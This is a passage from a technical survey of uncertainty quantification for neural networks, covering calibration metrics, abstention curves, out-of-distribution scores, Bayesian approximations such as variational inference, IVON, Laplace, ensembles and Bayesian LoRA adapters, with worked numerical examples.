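*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) relates these penalties to decisions. For example, a doctor might treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold $c$, which depends on how harmful needless treatment is compared with a missed disease. Each score is equivalent to an average loss over all thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally. NLL uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 25 times larger at a threshold of 0.01 than at 0.5, so it emphasizes decisions in which one kind of error is much less harmful than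 the other. Accuracy counts only the threshold 0.5, and ECE doesn't correspond to any weighting. Schneider and colleagues recommend choosing weights that match the harm users are likely to face from each kind of error. That is sound advice for a team that knows how harmful its errors are, but the designers of a general benchmark have to guess.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a network answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve. For example, suppose five predictions, in order of falling confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Answering only the first two gives 40% coverage and zero risk, while answering all five gives full coverage and 40% risk.

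| Answers given | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.40 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.197, and lower is better. A random order would give 0.40 on average, and the best order, with both errors last, would give 0.13. AURC also falls when a classifier makes fewer errors, even if its confidence scores are no better at separating errors from correct predictions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, therefore use excess AURC, which subtracts the best value attainable at the same accuracy. Here that gives 0.197 − 0.13 = 0.067.

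AURC gives more weight to errors made with higher confidence. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that each error has a weight of $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with lower confidence. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, while one ranked above 99% of predictions has a weight of 4.6.

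Coverage at risk, the largest share of inputs the network can answer while keeping selective risk within a limit, is easier to explain to a user. At a limit of 25%, the five predictions allow a coverage of 80%, even though stopping at 60% would break the limit. The measure can be unstable when the limit is strict, because a few errors can change the result. At 0.5%, a network that answers 200 images is allowed only one error. Wieczorek and colleagues tested a network on NLVR2, where it must judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. The mean network's coverage at 0.5% risk was 8.5%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points over five training runs. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study on identifying molecules, adds a useful precaution by checking on separate evaluation data that the risk stays within the target.

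### Rescaling barely changes the order

With two classes, dividing every logit by the same temperature keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so the risk-coverage curve cannot change. On NLVR2, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 5.9% to 1.2%, but Wieczorek and colleagues measured the same AURC and coverage at 0.5% risk before and after.

With more classes the order can shift a little. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example whose figures the following logits reproduce:

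| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 3, 2.9, 0 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The input with logits 2, 1 and 1 has two classes moderately below the top one, and a higher temperature brings both closer to it. The other input has one class that was already almost tied with the top one and another that stays far below it. Such swaps have little effect in practice. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three architectures on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the excess AURC largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the excess AURC most, because averaging several networks can move an input up or down the ranking.

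*Safety-Flag* (2026) found the same separation in language models that moderate content. When six models abstained on the half of the cases where they were least confident, the error rate fell by 7 to 14 percentage points more than when they abstained at random. The gains tracked how well confidence ranked the errors, not the ECE.

Rescaling can make calibration worse when a model is already well calibrated. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), where models label images pixel by pixel, rescaling raised one model's ECE from 0.035 to 0.043 without changing the ranking of uncertain pixels. Histogram binning, another calibration method, replaces every confidence in a bin with the same value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for abstention because it creates ties between inputs, which must then be broken at random.

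### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a score, and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input scores higher than a random familiar one. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Like AURC, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore doesn't imply that the scores can be read as probabilities.

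The simplest score is one minus the maximum probability. Another is the entropy of the predictive distribution,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. If a method supplies $M$ sampled predictions $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ with average $\bar p$, one can split the total entropy:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

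Expected entropy is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the sampled predictions disagree. Researchers also call it BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), after its use in choosing which examples to label.

Suppose two sampled predictions give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Other pairs with the same average split differently:

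| Probabilities of "cat" | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Maximum probability and total entropy are the same in every row, so only mutual information shows whether the predictions disagree or agree that the image is ambiguous. The middle row illustrates a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg point out, which is that mutual information stays low when predictions differ but each is spread out.

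Variance and mutual information are closely related. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use the approximation

$$I \approx \frac12\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\bar p_k}.$$

For 0.9 and 0.1, each class probability has a variance of 0.16, and the formula gives 0.32, while the exact value is 0.368. For 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.020, which matches the exact value to three decimals.

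### Which score suits which task

The best ranking of predictions for abstention runs from lowest to highest expected loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) and conclude that the ranking score should be total uncertainty, computed with the same loss as the task. If all errors have the same loss, this score is one minus the largest averaged class probability. Mutual information alone would be a poor score because it ignores ambiguity that also causes errors.

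One comparison of detection performance covered three measures of epistemic uncertainty in networks trained on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the OOD images and an ensemble as the source of uncertainty, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.872, and the sum of the variances of the class probabilities reached 0.868. A measure that counts only disagreement about the top class reached 0.776. This measure is zero whenever all the sampled predictions favor the same class, however much their probabilities differ.

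Toure and Stephens also found that mutual information detected OOD inputs better than maximum probability. They trained a network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and used newborns as the OOD group. The AUROC was 0.688 for maximum probability, 0.778 for summed variance, 0.802 for mutual information and 0.815 for their approximation to mutual information. Summed variance had the largest relative increase in average score from familiar patients to newborns, but its scores for the two groups overlapped more than those of mutual information, so choosing a detector by comparing averages would have led to a worse one.

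Toure and Stephens tested abstention on photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes and found that mutual information was better than maximum probability at deciding which cases to leave to a doctor. They counted only severe cases that the network classed as safe, instead of weighting all errors equally, so the result only appears to contradict Hofman and colleagues. A score that targeted the severe classes reduced the area under this risk curve to 0.285, compared with 0.436 for mutual information. When they obtained the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout instead, the areas were nearly equal, at 0.419 for the same score and 0.425 for mutual information. A result for a score under one posterior approximation may therefore not hold under another.

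AUROC also depends on the OOD data. House numbers don't differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in the same way that newborns differ from adult patients. Hofman and colleagues warn against assuming their detection result holds universally. Researchers dispute whether such scores measure unfamiliarity at all.

### Judging regression intervals

A regression network predicts a number, often as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its 95% interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$, and about 95% of the true values should fall inside. One should check other levels too, such as 50% and 80%, since the tails can be right while the middle is wrong. (Statisticians call this share "coverage" as well, but it has nothing to do with how many inputs a network answers.)

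The variance must include the noise in the data. In the ensemble example, the epistemic variance is 0.4 and the noise variance is 1, so the 95% interval extends 2.32 on either side of the mean. An interval based only on the epistemic variance extends 1.24 on either side and contains only about 70% of the outcomes if the total variance of 1.4 is correct.

Intervals of the same width for every input can also contain 95% of the values, much as the base-rate forecast is calibrated. One therefore needs the average width as well, or the NLL, which for a Gaussian is

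$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

per prediction. If the prediction is off by 2, the NLL is 2.92 for a variance of 1, 2.11 for a variance of 4 and 3.24 for a variance of 100, so both too little and too much variance cost something. Mean squared error ignores the variance completely.

Suppose a system answers when its variance is below the cost $\lambda$ of asking an expert. Schneider and colleagues show that the NLL then weights each cost by $1/\lambda^2$, as long as the costs and variances stay above some minimum. The NLL therefore emphasizes cases in which $\lambda$ is small.

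### Testing a propagation formula by itself

Poor uncertainty estimates at the output can come from a bad posterior or from a bad formula for passing variance through the layers. To test the formula alone, one draws many samples of the weights and inputs from a fixed distribution, runs them through the real layer, and compares the mean and variance of the results with the formula's values.

In the two-sensor example, the ReLU formula gives unit A's activation a mean of 0.89 and a variance of 1.70. The average of 4,000 samples has a standard error of 0.02, so a sampled mean of 0.80 would point to a mistake in the formula or the code.

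Estimating a variance accurately takes many samples. For Gaussian values, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $M$ samples is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$. This error is 82% for 4 samples, 10% for 200 and 2% for 4,000.

Wieczorek and colleagues tested their rule for layer normalization against sampling, with 4,000 samples for synthetic inputs and 200 for means and variances taken from trained networks. Their rule matched the sampled values closely, whereas the linear approximation from earlier work underestimated the variance. But the means and variances from trained networks came from their own propagation method, which assumes independent activations. The test can therefore show that the rule is accurate for one layer, but not whether earlier layers have introduced errors. Finding those errors requires sampling the weights repeatedly, running the whole network each time and recording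 the activations at every layer.

### Mistakes that distort comparisons

Tuning on the test set is the most damaging mistake. Fitting a temperature, variance scaling factor, prior width or confidence threshold to the test data makes the result look better than it would on new inputs. Wieczorek and colleagues used a separate validation split for both training settings and calibration. Likewise, a team that picks its detection score by AUROC on one OOD dataset should report the result on another.

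Reporting a single metric can reverse a conclusion. These are results from Wieczorek and colleagues for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 77.2 | 3.48 | 0.89 | 6.26 |
| Mean network with temperature scaling | 77.2 | 1.34 | 0.88 | 6.28 |
| Monte Carlo, 2 samples | 76.4 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 6.69 |
| Monte Carlo, 4 samples | 76.9 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 6.49 |
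| Their variance propagation | 77.5 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 6.18 |

Using two samples gives the best ECE in the table but the worst value in every other column. Ranking the methods by ECE alone would therefore put the least accurate one first.

In the table, variance propagation took 2.9 times as long as one sample, so comparing it with two and four samples is fair for a similar running time. The comparison doesn't show how propagation would do against converged sampling. On CIFAR-100, going from two samples to four still lowered the AURC from 2.47% to 2.32% and the ECE from 2.7% to 2.0%, and more samples might have improved both further. Too few samples also distort mutual information, which can't exceed $\ln M$ with $M$ samples and so is always zero with one.

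## Learning a distribution over weights and predicting by sampling

Averaging over uncertain weights requires a distribution to draw the weights from. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network, so researchers have developed several substitutes. Some methods learn the uncertainty during training, some measure it on a finished network, and some compare several networks. Most then predict by sampling.

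### One prediction by sampling

Let $q(\theta)$ be the approximate posterior and $f_\theta(x)$ the logits that the network computes with weights $\theta$. Monte Carlo sampling averages the probabilities from $M$ runs, each with newly drawn weights:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\theta_m}(x)\big),\qquad \theta_m\sim q(\theta).$$

Suppose only one weight in a two-class network is uncertain, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. It multiplies an activation of 2 to give the logit for "cat", which therefore has mean 3 and variance 9, as in the earlier examples. To sample the weight, we draw a number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, multiply it by 1.5 and add 1.5.

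| Random number | Weight | Logit | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.10 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| −1.2 | −0.30 | −0.6 | 0.354 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 5.7 | 0.997 |
| −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.500 |

The last column averages 0.71. The exact answer is 0.81, and the mean network gives 0.95. A real network needs millions of random numbers per run, but the steps are the same.

If the probability has variance $s^2$ from one run to the next, the sum of $M$ independent runs has variance $Ms^2$, because their variances add. Dividing the sum by $M$ to get the average divides the variance by $M^2$, which leaves $s^2/M$, or a standard error of $s/\sqrt M$. In the example $s$ is about 0.28, so the standard error is 0.14 with four runs and still 0.028 with a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many runs, however many weights the network has.

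Scores averaged over a test set level off after fewer runs. Sampling noise adds $s^2/M$ to the expected squared error of a probability. In the example, this added error is 0.019 with four runs and 0.001 with 64. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, found that more samples kept helping but with diminishing returns. For the language model GPT-2, averaging improved predictions only with more than eight samples.

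Predicting with very few weight samples can be worse than using the mean network without sampling, as in the ImageNet results of Wieczorek and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a small transformer's accuracy also fell, from 79.9% with the mean network to 78.3% with two samples and 79.3% with four.

### Variational inference

Variational inference finds the distribution by training. It uses a simple family for $q$, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior $p$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how close they are. It is the average of $\ln q - \ln p$ over draws from $q$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

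The posterior is unknown, but Bayes' rule allows one to rearrange the divergence:

$$\ln p(\mathcal D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}[\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior}).$$

The left side, the log evidence, doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence of $q$ from the posterior by the same amount. Computing the ELBO doesn't require knowing the posterior.

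Its first term rewards weights that explain the data, averaged over draws from $q$. The second term charges for moving away from the prior. For one weight with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the charge is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

With a standard normal prior, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.93 to the KL penalty in the training loss, while a weight left at the prior adds nothing. Training therefore narrows a weight's distribution only if the better fit lowers the loss by more than the penalty raises it.

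*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, a practical way to maximize the ELBO. Each training step draws a random number $\epsilon$ for every weight and sets the weight to $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$. It then runs the network and computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Because the weight is a simple function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the gradients for both follow from the ordinary gradient for the weight. The method stores twice as many numbers as an ordinary network.

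A Gaussian that treats weights as independent can't represent correlations between them, so it can underestimate uncertainty. Suppose two inputs are equal in every training example. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. If the weights are independent, their sum and difference have the same variance, so a $q$ that fits the data must give the difference a small variance too. A single Gaussian also covers only one region of good weights, although a deep network typically has many.

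Bayes by Backprop has also performed poorly on large networks, partly because sampling the weights makes the gradients noisy. Shen and colleagues found that even a 20-layer ResNet was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated on CIFAR-10 when trained with Bayes by Backprop than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

### IVON

Shen and colleagues propose a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices for large models, keep a running average of squared gradients for each weight. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) instead keeps a running estimate $h$ of the loss's curvature, and derives the weight's standard deviation from it:

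$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h+\delta)}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With 50,000 examples and $h+\delta=0.02$, $\sigma$ is 0.032. If the curvature stays the same, four times as much data halves $\sigma$.

Estimating curvature usually takes a lot of computation, but IVON estimates it from the gradient it already computes. It draws a weight $\theta$ from a distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, computes the gradient $g$ there, and uses $g\,(\theta-m)/\sigma^2$ as its estimate of the curvature. If the loss has slope $g_0$ and curvature $c$ at the mean, then $g=g_0+c\,(\theta-m)$. Averaging the estimate over many draws cancels the slope term and leaves $c$.

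Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computational requirements as nearly identical to Adam's. A small ResNet took 0.38 hours to train with either IVON or AdamW. But two sizes of GPT-2 took longer with IVON, at 18.5 hours against 15.0 and 44.7 against 37.5, increases of 23% and 19%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra sampling step and unoptimized code are responsible.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gave these results:

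| Training and prediction | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean network | 77.3 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5 | 0.022 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from training with IVON and required no sampling, but sampling accounted for most of the improvement in calibration over SGD. However, IVON works poorly with batch normalization, and a bad starting value for $h$ can ruin training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.7% with a starting value of 0.5 but no better than chance with 0.001.

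### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which Kristiadi and colleagues used for the last layer, can also cover all the weights of a trained network. It centers a Gaussian on them, and with the usual simplification of the curvature, the inverse covariance is

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_n^\top\Lambda_n J_n+S_0^{-1},$$

where $J_n$ holds the change in each logit for a small change in each weight, $\Lambda_n$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the logits change, and $S_0$ is the prior covariance. For two classes, $\Lambda_n$ is $p(1-p)$. Suppose there is one weight with a prior variance of 1, and 100 training examples with $J_n=1$ and $p=0.9$. The sum is 100 × 0.09 = 9, the prior adds 1, and the variance is 1/10.

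The full covariance matrix of the weights is far too large for a deep network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its covariance matrix has a trillion entries. One can keep only the diagonal, or use a Kronecker factorization, which builds the layer's matrix from one factor for its inputs and one for its outputs, with two million entries in total.

Sampling weights from this Gaussian can produce very poor predictions. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020), Immer, Korzepa and Bauer trace the problem to the simplified curvature formula, which is exact only if the logits change linearly with the weights. They illustrate it with a small classifier whose true posterior is lopsided. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, it extends into a region where the true posterior has almost no probability, and weights sampled from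 that region gave extremely wrong predictions.

Their remedy is to predict with the same linear model that the formula assumes:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta^*)+J(x)\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ are the trained weights. In the small example this closely matched predictions from the true posterior. The logits are now Gaussian with covariance $J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top$, so one can sample the few logits instead of rerunning the network. In exchange, one must compute $J(x)$ for every new input. The approximation still covers only the region around one trained network.

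### Dropout, SWAG, ensembles and last layers

In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at prediction time. They interpreted the random switching as a form of approximate variational inference. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training, but the amount of noise depends largely on the dropout rate someone chose. In the earlier dropout example, the activation of 3 has a variance of 9 whether the training set holds a thousand images or a million.

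SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records the weights at several points late in an SGD run and fits a Gaussian to them. If one weight takes the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, its mean is 1.0 and its variance is 0.02. SWAG adds little computation to training, but the variance depends on the size of the training steps as well as on the data.

The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so they can settle in quite different regions of good weights, which a single Gaussian can't cover. But the ensemble doesn't represent the spread of good weights around each member. An ensemble of M networks also needs M times as much storage as a single network, and M times as much compute for training and prediction.

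Last-layer methods run most of the network once and repeatedly sample only the weights of the small final layer. The distribution over these weights can come from the Laplace approximation, dropout or variational inference. Variational Bayesian last layers, which Harrison, Willes and Snoek introduced in 2024, train this distribution together with the rest of the network, using a version of the ELBO that needs no sampling.

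Shen and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace, linearized | 91.5 | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.5 | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.7 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
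| Five IVON networks | 94.4 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Combining five IVON networks gave the best accuracy and NLL but a higher ECE than a single IVON network, probably because averaging networks that are already calibrated makes them underconfident. IVON's developers ran this comparison, using a network that is tiny by current standards. Even in their tests, an ordinary ensemble beat a single IVON network on accuracy and NLL.

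### Calibration under distribution shift

The results so far are for test images from the same source as the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison on altered data. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The ensembles had ten members, and the sampling methods used 128 draws. The table gives the median and, after the slash, the 75th percentile of ECE over the 80 corrupted versions.

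| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

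Ensembles performed best under the more damaging corruptions. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from their size. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain.

On ImageNet, dropout had a low ECE because its confidence matched its accuracy better than the ordinary network's did, but its probabilities were worse overall. Its median Brier score was 0.754, worse than the ordinary network's 0.733 and the ensemble's 0.667.

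The ranking also depended on the dataset. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on clean images and the best under strong shift, but Ovadia and colleagues couldn't get it to work well on ImageNet or with a network for text. When they randomized some categories in advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no calibration.

### Near-exact posteriors

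These results suggested that averaging over weights protects against shift, and that a better approximation to the posterior would protect more. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats a setting of the weights as a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground is more probable. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps and uses the endpoint as the next sample, subject to a test that corrects for errors in the path.

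Given enough time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the true posterior, but each sample for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The full run used 512 specialized processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, so HMC served only as a research tool.

The near-exact posterior had higher accuracy and a better NLL than an ensemble of 50 networks on clean data, but it was the worst method tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Under the strongest pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network.

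A follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), offers an explanation. In the MNIST digits, some pixels near the border are black (value zero) in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it never affects the fit and its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes this one to zero.

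Suppose a corruption raises 50 of these pixels to 1, and their weights have a prior variance of 0.1. The pre-activation of each first-layer unit gains a variance of 50 × 0.1 = 5. If its mean is 0, ReLU turns this into an average activation of 0.89, as it did for unit A in the two-sensor example. The Bayesian average therefore changes in response to pixels the network has learned nothing about, while the ordinary network's output stays the same.

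The same happens with any weighted sum of inputs that is constant throughout the training data, because the posterior along that direction is again the prior. To check this, the researchers added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the ordinary network. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

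Ensembles avoid this problem because each member is an ordinary trained network. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. Variational inference with independent weights did well under shift too, perhaps because it underestimates the spread along directions in weight space that the data don't determine, as in the example with two equal inputs. If so, part of its robustness comes from a defect in the approximation. Good results on corrupted images are therefore poor evidence that a method has approximated the posterior well.

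The researchers tried two remedies. One changes the prior for the first layer, giving its weights the covariance

$$\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{data}}+\varepsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Directions in which the data never vary then have almost no variance in the prior, and so almost none in the posterior. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, but they still did worse than an ordinary network when the contrast changed.

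The other remedy is a "cold" posterior, which raises the posterior density to a power above 1 and so makes it narrower. It helped against noise, but it made results worse on MNIST images with changed brightness or added stripes, and the average improvement was small.

### Uncertain adapters for language models

Fitting a distribution over every weight of a large language model is rarely practical. Recent work instead fits one only over the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to specialize the model for a task. The standard design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ with a rank of 8 have 65,536 in total.

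Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared ways of making the adapter uncertain in Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and in related models that also read images. Besides dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation, they tested three methods designed for adapters:

- BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$.
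- ScalaBL inserts a short random vector $s$ between the matrices, so the update is $B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$. At rank 8 it needs only eight variances per matrix.
- TFB (training-free Bayesianization) adds noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.

On OpenBookQA, a science quiz that earlier papers had often used, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB and TFB at every model size. Samplawski and colleagues argue that several of the usual tests leave an adapter little to learn. On another quiz, training an adapter raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian methods did little more than calibrate the model in an elaborate way.

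The amount of training data mattered more. On Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test that comes in several sizes, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores when the training set was small, but all the methods' scores converged as it grew. On medical images with heavy added noise, ordinary adapters still assigned high confidence to their wrong answers, while the confidence of most Bayesian adapters fell. Temperature scaling was competitive on these images too.

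The clearest advantage appeared in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which ten examples to label next. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a better NLL than the ordinary adapters, and ScalaBL, which several of the researchers also developed, did especially well. But the Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information and the others by entropy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the posterior.

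Drawing ten samples meant running the whole model ten times, even though only the adapter's weights were sampled. The Laplace version avoided these repeated runs but was still slower than an ordinary adapter, and its memory use grew steeply with model size.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report larger gains from a related design. It reduced the ECE by up to 84% relative to standard LoRA in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and it takes about 1.2 times the resources to train. The results of Samplawski and colleagues suggest that temperature scaling is a stronger baseline than standard LoRA.

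### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether one can still influence training and on how many runs are feasible per prediction. The table gives resource use as a multiple of that for one ordinary network, and $M$ is the number of samples.

| Method | What it requires | Training cost | Prediction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | held-out data | 1 | 1 |
| Linearized Laplace | finished weights, training data | 1, plus a curvature estimate | 1, plus derivatives |
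| Monte Carlo dropout | a network trained with dropout | 1 | $M$ |
| SWAG | weights from late in training | slightly above 1 | $M$ |
| IVON | control of the whole training run | 1 to 1.2 | $M$ |
| Deep ensemble of five | five training runs | 5 | 5 |
| Last-layer methods | access to the final layer | about 1 | slightly above 1 |

A team that has only a finished network and wants calibrated probabilities for familiar inputs should start with temperature scaling. Samplawski and colleagues give the same advice for adapters. Temperature scaling won't reorder the predictions much, so a team that needs better abstention will need another method. If the training data are available, the Laplace approximation is an option for small and medium-sized networks. If the network already uses dropout, leaving it on during prediction is another option, and its only drawback is slower prediction.

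A team about to train a network can use IVON and decide later whether to sample, since the mean network is accurate by itself. For inputs that may differ from the training data, an ensemble of five networks has the strongest record among these methods, if the team has enough compute for it. With large models, ensembles of adapters need less compute, although Samplawski and colleagues found that BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL often did better with less training.

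Last-layer methods take little compute, but they treat all weights below the final layer as certain. The logit's variance, $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, depends on the input only through the activations $\phi$ that reach that layer. If the earlier layers give a truck nearly the same activations as a dog, the truck's logit gets nearly the same variance as the dog's. With uncertain weights throughout the network, different draws could produce different activations for the truck, which would show that the model is uncertain about it.

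The results of Ovadia and colleagues fit this account. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout throughout the network had a median ECE of 0.034, while dropout before the last layer alone had 0.136, slightly worse than the ordinary network. They concluded that last-layer methods do worse than an ordinary network under shift, but in their ImageNet results, last-layer dropout lowered the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.071, about as much as temperature scaling did.

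## Computing the mean and variance of each activation in one pass

Moment propagation replaces repeated sampling runs with a single pass in which each layer computes the means and variances of its outputs from those of its inputs. This section gives the rules for variance propagation, a version that treats the activations in a layer as independent and so ignores their covariances.

### The procedure

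For a plain network of weighted sums and ReLU units, the steps are:

1. Give each input a mean and a variance. The mean is the measured value, and the variance is zero if the input is exact.
2. Compute the mean and variance of each pre-activation from those of the inputs, weights and bias.
3. Treat the pre-activation as Gaussian and compute its mean and variance after ReLU.
4. Use the results as the inputs of the next layer, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last weighted sum.
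5. In a classifier, average the softmax over the spread of the logits. In regression, add the noise variance of the data to the variance of the output.

Step 2 works for distributions of any shape, but step 3 assumes a Gaussian. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian. An activation is far from Gaussian right after ReLU because it is often exactly zero, but the next layer adds up many such activations, and their sum is closer to Gaussian.

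### Weighted sums

Take one weight $w$ and one input $x$ that vary independently. The mean of their product is the product of their means. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

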